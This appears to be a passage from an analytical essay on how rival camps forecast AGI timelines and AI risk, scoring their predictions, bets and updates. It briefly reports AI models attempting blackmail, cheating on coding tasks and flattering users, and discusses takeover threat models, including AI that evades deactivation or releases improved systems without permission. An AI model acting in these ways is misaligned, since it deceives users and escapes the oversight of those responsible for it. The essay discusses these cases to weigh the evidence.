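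The two sides may also mean different things by "strong AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system is strong AGI depends partly on its environment, and that nobody can build one in a laboratory without long feedback from the real world. If a company announced a system that matched top humans in every internal test, Kokotajlo might count it as strong AGI and Narayanan might not. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that people may not be able to recognize AGI even after somebody has built it.

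The deeper disagreement is about what would happen if AI took over AI research. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years of its 2025 reply, and to become capable enough to overcome the limits on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument. AI companies have little regulation to slow them down and are already skilled at using their own models, so slow adoption in hospitals wouldn't delay them. A superintelligent AI could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

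Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design. A superintelligence might invent a cancer drug, but the drug would still need clinical trials, which often take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. In 2025 they also thought researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement. So they disagreed with Kokotajlo's group about both whether it would happen soon and what would follow, but considered only the second a crux.

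In a footnote to their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, though they didn't say how much more likely. They also said that a disappointing model such as GPT-5 shouldn't win them supporters and that a breakthrough shouldn't lose them any, because their theory is about AI's effects rather than its abilities. This position is consistent, but it means that most news about AI can't test their theory.

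Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that a contest could test. They expect that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason to think humans had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had meant teams of trained people with good data and simple software, not the unaided human brain. The prediction has no date or probability, and the two sides would have to agree on which software the human team could use.

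A reader of the joint article asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The article doesn't answer this, but its authors said they were working together on measurements that would show which of their two futures was coming.

### The claims after a year

Benchmark scores have risen roughly as everyone expected, and by the end of 2026 AI had largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025. Reliability has improved much less. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote that Narayanan gave in July, compares models released over about two years on two benchmarks. Their accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A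 business can automate work with the first but not the second. These results fit the joint claim that AI may still fail at routine work in 2029, but they don't favor either side, because both accepted that claim.

The joint article predicted that AI wouldn't be able to discover new science "independently" by early 2029, which already looks doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The article's authors could reply that a human took part, or that mathematics isn't science. Yudkowsky and Christiano left the same ambiguity when they discussed a proof of this hypothesis in 2021.

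The evidence on whether AI is speeding up research "dramatically" is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that programmers spend most of their time deciding what to build and checking that it works, which AI does little to shorten. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased code written eightfold but software releases by only 30%. This fits the joint prediction that when AI automates one part of a process, another part becomes the bottleneck.

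By contrast, METR estimated in its November 2026 report on Anthropic that the company has been making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's estimate of the pace is a more direct measure than software releases, because the two groups disagree specifically about AI research. But the joint article doesn't say whether doubling the pace would count as dramatic.

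Outsiders also can't check all of METR's evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed what METR considered its most useful evidence, supposedly because it might help competitors. Both groups of authors had wanted the public to learn quickly about the latest trends in AI capabilities.

### How each side has moved

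Kokotajlo's group changed its forecasts for strong AGI several times. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Larsen's and Lifland's were 2031. By the time of the joint article, all three had moved their forecasts two to four years later, which made it easier for them to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the next few years.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that most of the measures behind the 65% were things like benchmark scores and data center construction. The AI 2027 group itself estimated that AI had sped up researchers by only 17% as much as the group had predicted.

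By the spring, their forecasts had started to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and began using the speedup from AI coding tools to make their forecasts.

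METR's report then persuaded them to make a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with this AI would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

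That second milestone is close to the joint article's definition of strong AGI, so at least two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, may no longer accept that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029. Even a forecaster at the low end, who gives 35% before 2028, would reach even odds before 2029 by assigning another 15 points to 2028. The two groups now seem to have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find in July 2025.

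Alexander, who didn't take part in the joint article, has longer timelines. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He also gave a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of reaching that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is mainly about this delay between ability and use. They expect it to last decades but haven't given a probability.

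Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis but take self-improvement more seriously than in their original essay, which barely discussed it. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. This makes the framework harder to refute, because Narayanan could treat such a break as the point where it stops applying rather than as proof that it was wrong. The joint article has the same ambiguity, since it describes a world with strong AGI within ten years as one where the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

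In September, Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research work AI was doing. Narayanan predicted no sudden change even if AI could do 100% of the tasks in most office jobs, because people would still do the essential work that nobody can specify, which falls between tasks. Doing this work would also help people stay in control. But "full" recursive self-improvement could remove that control, so Narayanan thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power, and the two sides have moved closer on this point.

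Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in what appears to be the same chart and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, so the two sides will expect different things to follow if AI takes over all of Anthropic's research tasks. That could make a good conditional forecast, but the two sides would have to predict a speed, such as how many times faster than the historical rate AI is improving a year after the last task is automated. "No sudden change" would be the wrong wording, because the AI Futures Project accepted in its 2025 reply that progress would be continuous. It compared progress to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down.

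### Whether anyone can score the two sides against each other

The joint article took a two-day workshop and a few rounds of editing. It showed that people known for opposite views expected similar things until about 2029 and agreed on a list of policies. Yudkowsky and Christiano had needed months to learn as much about each other. The article also showed readers that good benchmark scores and clumsy AI assistants were both poor evidence for either view.

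But the article has no question to which both sides assigned a probability. It names no judge, and neither side promises to change its view by a stated amount. The three medians can be compared with what happens, but only to assess Kokotajlo's group. That group's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup METR reported. The result counted against the model but not in favor of Narayanan and Kapoor, who hadn't published a number. If they had given that speedup a 1% chance, the result could have favored Kokotajlo's group by up to 4 to 1.

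A rough answer from Narayanan and Kapoor would be enough to change this. Suppose they put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at less than 5%, and we use 50% for Kokotajlo's group, the middle of its range. The likelihood ratio would then favor Kokotajlo's group by more than 10 to 1 if it happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor by about 2 to 1 if it didn't. Both sides would still have to agree on a judge, who might also have to decide whether a deliberate slowdown had voided the forecast.

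Narayanan and Kapoor are unlikely to accept such an offer in this form. They told Kokotajlo's group that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025, but declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They would rather measure what AI does now. In 2026 they worked on CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks. Both sides could forecast the results of tests like these before each round and be scored on their forecasts, without either having to describe 2045.

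The research organization RAND proposed a different kind of common ground in March 2026. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, whatever strategy people favor: a society in which humans keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to make such a society possible. They hope that people who disagree about AI will work on plans for both. Kokotajlo's and Narayanan's groups had to define strong AGI together before they could compare their views, whereas RAND's *Framing the Challenge* describes trying to move past disputes over definitions to practical consequences. This approach may suit governments that have to act before the dispute is over, but it doesn't involve predictions from either camp.

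## Which predictions have come due, and how the camps did

The joint article made almost no predictions that readers can score, but the 2022 tournament and the 2023 study recorded probabilities from both sides. Most of those forecasts run until 2030. The results so far favor AI experts over superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, and the skeptics over the concerned group on one question about mathematics. Neither result is much evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

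### The tournament's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They were about AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
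|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, but the experts by less. Their median date for the Olympiad gold medal was five years too late, and the superforecasters' was ten. Much the same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they aren't independent, and multiplying their ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor would overstate the evidence. If the results amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is something like 3 to 1.

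Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, probably partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only about AI. People who work in a field may tend to be optimistic about its progress, in which case the AI experts' advantage was partly luck.

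Individual participants in both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they didn't beat the simple rules of always predicting no change or always predicting that the current trend will continue. Many of the questions suited these rules, because they asked about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the medians didn't beat extending the current trend. This somewhat supports Christiano's habit of extending trends.

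The institute also found that participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. It concluded that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range estimates to trust. However, the accuracy scores combine AI with every other subject, so someone who foresaw the AI results could have lost that advantage by misjudging hydrogen prices. Comparing accuracy on only the AI questions would be a fairer test of the two camps, though four questions with correlated outcomes could hardly settle which camp forecasts better.

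One tournament question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, and a "no" would hardly favor either group.

### The 2023 cruxes in December 2026

The questions in the 2023 study also run until 2030, except for one that runs until 2070. The quoted phrases below come from the wording Rosenberg and colleagues gave participants. "Open" means the deadline hasn't passed and nothing has clearly met the question's wording.

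| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | Met, subject to a panel |
| AI can "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" | 65% | 70% | Open |
| AI creates a better programmer of AI systems "without being asked", and releases it without permission | 10% | 2% | Open |
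| METR or a similar project concludes that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and "successfully evade being deactivated" in the wild | 25% | 1% | Open |
| The US government "implements regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed" | 80% | 10% | Open |

The mathematics question covers famous open problems from two lists, David Hilbert's from 1900 and the Millennium Prize problems from 2000, which are worth $1 million each. In September 2026, AI produced a computer-checked solution to the prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that formal validation could take several years, but the study's question doesn't require the prize to have been awarded. The Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Alpöge proved in November, is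 on both lists.

A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers will make the final decision on whether people found "the key pieces of a solution" by prompting an AI system. The AI doesn't have to work alone, so Alpöge's part in the proof doesn't rule out a yes, though it might rule one out for the joint article's claim about "independently" discovering new science. The panel would have to read the question very strangely to answer no.

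A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

- Skeptics: (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64
- Concerned: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

Both groups did badly, and the skeptics did somewhat better. The likelihood ratio is 2 in their favor, but ten-minute forecasts by 22 people are too little evidence to move a reader who had trusted the groups equally to the 67% chance it implies that the skeptics are the better guide. The result does show that fear of AI and an expectation of fast progress are separate things. The skeptics thought AI twice as likely as the other group did to solve one of these problems and gave a slightly higher figure for AI coding, yet they put the risk of catastrophe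 more than a hundred times lower.

Neither group had thought the answer would matter much. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved one of the problems and about 24% if it didn't. The skeptics' medians were 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The proofs of 2026 should therefore have made the median concerned participant slightly less worried, if anything.

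The answers to the open questions depend heavily on a few words. AI can write programs of more than 10,000 lines, but some successes don't show that it can do so reliably and without bugs. The groups' forecasts on this question are so close that the answer would hardly help to tell them apart. AI now does much of the research work at Anthropic, but at people's request. If an AI started improving AI software and releasing it on its own initiative, the result would favor the concerned group 5 to 1. The METR question requires all three abilities together. By contrast, the testing question is worded so loosely that a rule covering one narrow kind of AI might satisfy it, and it has no designated judge.

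A tally in 2026 is also biased. A question can be answered "yes" as soon as the event happens but "no" only after the deadline passes, so every early answer is a "yes". That normally helps whichever group gave the higher probabilities. Excluding the 2070 question and the quick versions of the three topics that the study asked about twice leaves 33 questions. The concerned group gave the higher median on 26 of them, the skeptics on four, and they tied on three. Mathematics was one of the skeptics' four, so their early lead is partly an accident of which question was resolved first.

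The same figures provide a rough test for 2030. The medians add up to about eight expected "yes" answers for the concerned group and about four for the skeptics. Correlation between the questions doesn't change these expected totals, although it makes very high or low totals more likely. The concerned group also gave higher probabilities to events that have little to do with AI becoming powerful, such as a war between major powers or a collapse in AI investment. If fewer of these events happen than the concerned group expected, the skeptics' total could be closer even if the concerned group is right about AI.

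### Who expected too little

Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and in October 2026 he compared that article and other people's forecasts with what had happened. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. He judged that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

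Todd's own record was mixed. In August 2025, Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel expected, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23% on a competitive programming test for the same date, and AI reached 53% a year early. However, three of the five formal forecasts that Todd graded fell within the predicted range.

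Revenue also grew faster than predicted. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which Todd counts among the most accurate forecasts, predicted annual revenue of only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The skeptics' 20% forecast from 2023 looks rather good by comparison, even though it gave AI until 2030.

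Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. Progress tends to be steady on a logarithmic scale, so an AI score that rises from 2% to 4% on a test may later rise from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

Other forecasters did better over a single year. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best AI result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on a test of AI research and fairly close on two others, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking. These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score for 2025 than Todd expected for 2026, even though Todd was more bullish than most of another panel. The two surveys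 may have counted scores differently. If they didn't, whether forecasters underestimated AI depends a great deal on which forecasters were surveyed.

Most of the underestimates were about AI's abilities or revenue. Forecasters were much closer on its wider effects. Most expected workers to be using AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd and most others also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Pessimists can cite AI's abilities in support of their view, while skeptics can cite the lack of a large economic effect. Narayanan and Kapoor theorize that the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects will stay wide for decades.

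### A bet that ended early

In April 2022, a LessWrong post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones. The bet could run to the start of 2026 at even odds or to the start of 2030 at 3 to 1.

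Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds on the earlier date. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 to win $500 on the later one, which made sense only if he was at least 75% sure that AI would reach two of the milestones by then.

Barnett soon began to doubt the bet. A language model did unexpectedly well on MATH a few months later, and Barnett downloaded the problems for the first time and found many of them easy. He conceded in March 2023, when he thought he hadn't yet lost but almost certainly would, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett had also gone back over the whole list:

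| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | The existing trend would get there, and guessing alone scores 25% |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion of hardware | Another three and a half years of the same growth would be enough |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need no real mathematical insight |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Some wrong programs pass its checks |
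| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at nearly human speed | Still a sound prediction |
| A Tesla that drives itself 100,000 miles per major mistake | Most people drive much further than that in their lives |

Six of the seven were therefore easier than they had seemed, and forecasters would have learned some of this in advance if they had spent an afternoon with the test questions. Christiano had doubled his forecast for the Olympiad after similarly looking at old exam papers.

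Critics' more basic complaint was that the bet didn't test the claim it answered. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could consistently refuse a bet that required 75% confidence, even on easier milestones. Barnett put his own chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%, but took it because at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Both sides could therefore have agreed that AI would probably reach two milestones by 2030.

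After the concession, a reader argued that Barnett should now accept the original post's timeline of three to seven years. Barnett disagreed because he saw a wide gap between doing well on tests and changing the world, one that regulation or war could widen. His median date for AI to transform human life radically had already moved from about 2070 to 2047. That was a large change, but Barnett and Besiroglu hadn't said beforehand how far losing would move their forecasts, so there was no agreed way to judge whether it was large enough.

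### Whether people updated as promised

Another bettor, Kelvin, did say in advance what a poor result for AI would mean. The 2023 post *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes Kelvin's bet with Michael Vassar, with Zvi Mowshowitz as judge. Kelvin hoped that people who doubted AI would also commit in advance, because people who haven't thought about an event beforehand can accept it without surprise. If AI didn't at least come close to gold, Kelvin would conclude that superintelligence was further away, and that AI needed better ways of searching for solutions more than it needed bigger models. AI won gold in 2025, so Kelvin never had to draw those conclusions. The post includes no matching promise from Vassar, who was on the losing side.

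One commenter under the post, evidently Christiano, wrote that a gold medal in 2023 would make them expect transformative AI "well before 2030". A reader remembered a milder promise from the bet with Yudkowsky, in which a gold medal by 2025 would raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 to about 40%. The two promises are compatible, since an earlier medal would be stronger evidence and GPT-4 had come out in between. But a promised update can quickly go out of date, because people make it assuming they will learn nothing else important before the result, and in AI they usually learn something important in the meantime.

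That makes it hard to say whether Christiano kept the promise. He has certainly moved in the direction he expected, and apparently much further than he expected. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, unless progress slows down. In early 2022 he gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. The new forecast came sixteen months after the medal, with other news in between, so nobody can tell how much of the change the medal caused.

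Christiano is also one of five alignment researchers named in the concerned group's top crux for 2030, which is whether three of the five will halve their estimates of the risk. The other four are Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that he meant a situation in which AI systems run things and even a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and the three-year risk at close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*).

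These numbers aren't answers to the study's question, which covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he could in principle become more worried about takeover and less about extinction. Still, he doesn't sound close to halving his estimate. If he doesn't, three of the other four would have to halve theirs for the question to resolve yes.

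In 2023, the median concerned participant expected to be at 32% if the researchers didn't halve their estimates, while the median skeptic expected not to move. If the participants still stand by those answers, Christiano's lectures should already have pushed the camps slightly further apart, since they make it less likely that the researchers will halve their estimates. Only a new survey of the same 22 people could confirm this, and it would also need to cover what else had changed their minds.

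Christiano's forecasts will start to come due in November 2027. If there has been no takeover by then, the result will favor a skeptic who gave takeover almost no chance over Christiano by only about 10 to 9. The three-year forecast could eventually count for more, at 2 to 1, but only if both sides agree that the companies took no proactive steps.

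## Why both camps find it hard to commit to numbers

Christiano's forecasts include both probabilities and dates. Most people in the two camps avoid giving both, and many think they are right to. Pessimists argue that they can foresee where AI is heading but not the steps on the way, while many skeptics argue that nobody has enough evidence to put a number on the risk. People on both sides may also gain little from making a forecast that anyone can check.

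### Predicting the end but not the path

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the pessimists' position on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they compare predicting a superintelligence to predicting a game against Stockfish, a chess program far better than they are. They couldn't predict its moves without playing as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would win. They likewise expect a smarter AI to be harder to predict move by move, but more certain to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

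Climate scientists can say something about 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. But a commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that forecasts for 2100 almost always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would look suspicious without them. Someone who can predict an endpoint doesn't have to predict everything before it, but their theory should usually imply something about the years in between.

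The chess comparison also covers only half of the pessimists' case. It supports the claim that a superintelligent AI would get what it wanted, but the camps disagree at least as much about what it would want. Stockfish's goal is known because its programmers chose it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that nobody intended. Companies train AI systems all the time, so this part of the theory ought to have consequences that people can check now.

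Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such checks can reassure anyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they argue that engineers have to align an AI before it is able to kill everyone, and that the alignment must still hold once it is able, in conditions nobody could test safely. They imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country and tests him first as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but perhaps only because the townspeople could still beat him up or deny him the job. They add that researchers might trick a weak AI into believing it could seize power, but the test would cover only systems dumb enough to be fooled.

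A critic quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that the two situations differ but thinks they may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* adds that AI will probably pass through many levels of power in between, such as that of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and that people could learn from the mistakes of AI systems at a similar level. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy to dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however quickly they grew up.

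### What follows if nothing can be observed in advance

If everything people will see before a catastrophe is equally probable on both views, each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who began at 80% should therefore stay there, and so should someone who began at 1%. Neither years of good behavior by AI nor any amount of bad behavior would be evidence for either camp.

The optimists' view would be just as untestable. Pessimists once disagreed with people who thought AI would never become very powerful, and they have largely won that argument. But that doesn't count against optimists who also expected powerful AI.

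Some pessimists do think recent events support them. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sabien, who endorses the book, wrote that the institute's core predictions about current AI systems "are being borne out", citing deception and hacking among other examples. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence, including a Claude model that tried blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. They say one would expect such evidence if AI had "alien drives".

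Barnett and Besiroglu, who had lost the bet on AI milestones, draw the opposite conclusion from the same list in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written with Ege Erdil. People also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the three think the cases fit human-like drives better than alien ones. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence because companies train chatbots to seem friendly.

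If seeing weak evidence supports a view, not seeing it has to count against that view. Suppose a pessimist thinks cases like these had a 90% chance of appearing if training produces alien goals, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Seeing them multiplies the odds on alien goals by 1.5. If none had appeared, the odds would have fallen to a quarter of their earlier value (10/40), and the pessimist would have had to become much less worried. Neither side had published figures like these beforehand, so readers can't tell whether either would have kept to them.

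Pessimists can reply that their case rests on general arguments about goals and power, and on how little researchers understand the systems they build, and has never depended on watching AI misbehave. To critics who call this unscientific, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that space probes also have to work the first time in conditions nobody can fully reproduce, and that engineers sometimes succeed, but with much better theories than AI researchers have. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery and will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's physics would fail despite its huge record of successful predictions, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

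Reasoning can justify changing one's mind without any new observation, as a mathematical proof does. But if the pessimists' case rests entirely on reasoning, a skeptic who has studied the argument and remains unconvinced has no future event to test it against. The Newton example shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but the camps disagree about how often that happens, which the example doesn't show.

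### Why skeptics distrust the probabilities

Many skeptics object to the numbers themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government should restrict people's freedom only for reasons it can explain to them. They see three ways to justify a probability and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

- **Past cases.** A car insurer can look up the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animals or the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.
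- **A tested model.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should happen. Forecasters have tried to estimate when AI will match the human brain's computing power, but with much shakier assumptions, and the result wouldn't show whether people could control the AI.
- **Personal judgment.** The forecaster asks for trust without a full explanation. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

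The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for the kind of AI that exists today. This is close to the pessimists' argument about before and after. Both camps accept that today's data don't settle what future systems will do, but they disagree about what to assume instead.

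Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record could justify trusting someone's judgment about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The other forecaster is better, but a test would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing this with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

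These enormous figures depend on the setup, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and few of the questions are about rare events. Suppose instead that both answer 300 independent questions about one-in-a-million events. The forecaster who always says 1% would expect three to happen, and would give only a 5% chance to none happening. With enough suitable questions, people could detect the error fairly quickly. But nobody has 300 independent cases that resemble AI takeover, so the objection still holds in practice.

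Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. They add that the penalty under a logarithmic score is unlimited for a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a higher number. This last argument is weaker, because someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is their actual probability.

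### Why decisions need probabilities anyway

Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities are useful even for rare or unique events. They let people track who has been right about AI, and policymakers can use them alongside scenarios and other tools.

A government also can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to put a number on it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. If the government rejects it purely on expected cost, it is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.02%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay raised a similar objection, asking how anyone could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

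Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help over a wide range of risk estimates and are worth having even if the risk is negligible. This works when such policies exist, but somebody still has to decide how wide the range is. They do hint at a number of their own. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15% estimate of doom optimistic, they wrote that it was about a thousand times too high to be called that, which implies that the highest estimate they would call optimistic is about 0.015%.

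### Reporting belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a CSET brief, proposes a way to show how much of an estimate reflects ignorance. In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so their belief in rolling a star, in Lohn's sense, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its plausibility is 4/6. If they assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

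For AI, Lohn would ask experts to divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Plausibility is everything except the evidence against. To get a probability, Lohn ignores the ignorance and divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence on both sides. The two groups in the 2023 study could then have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe:

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
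|---|---|---|---|---|---|
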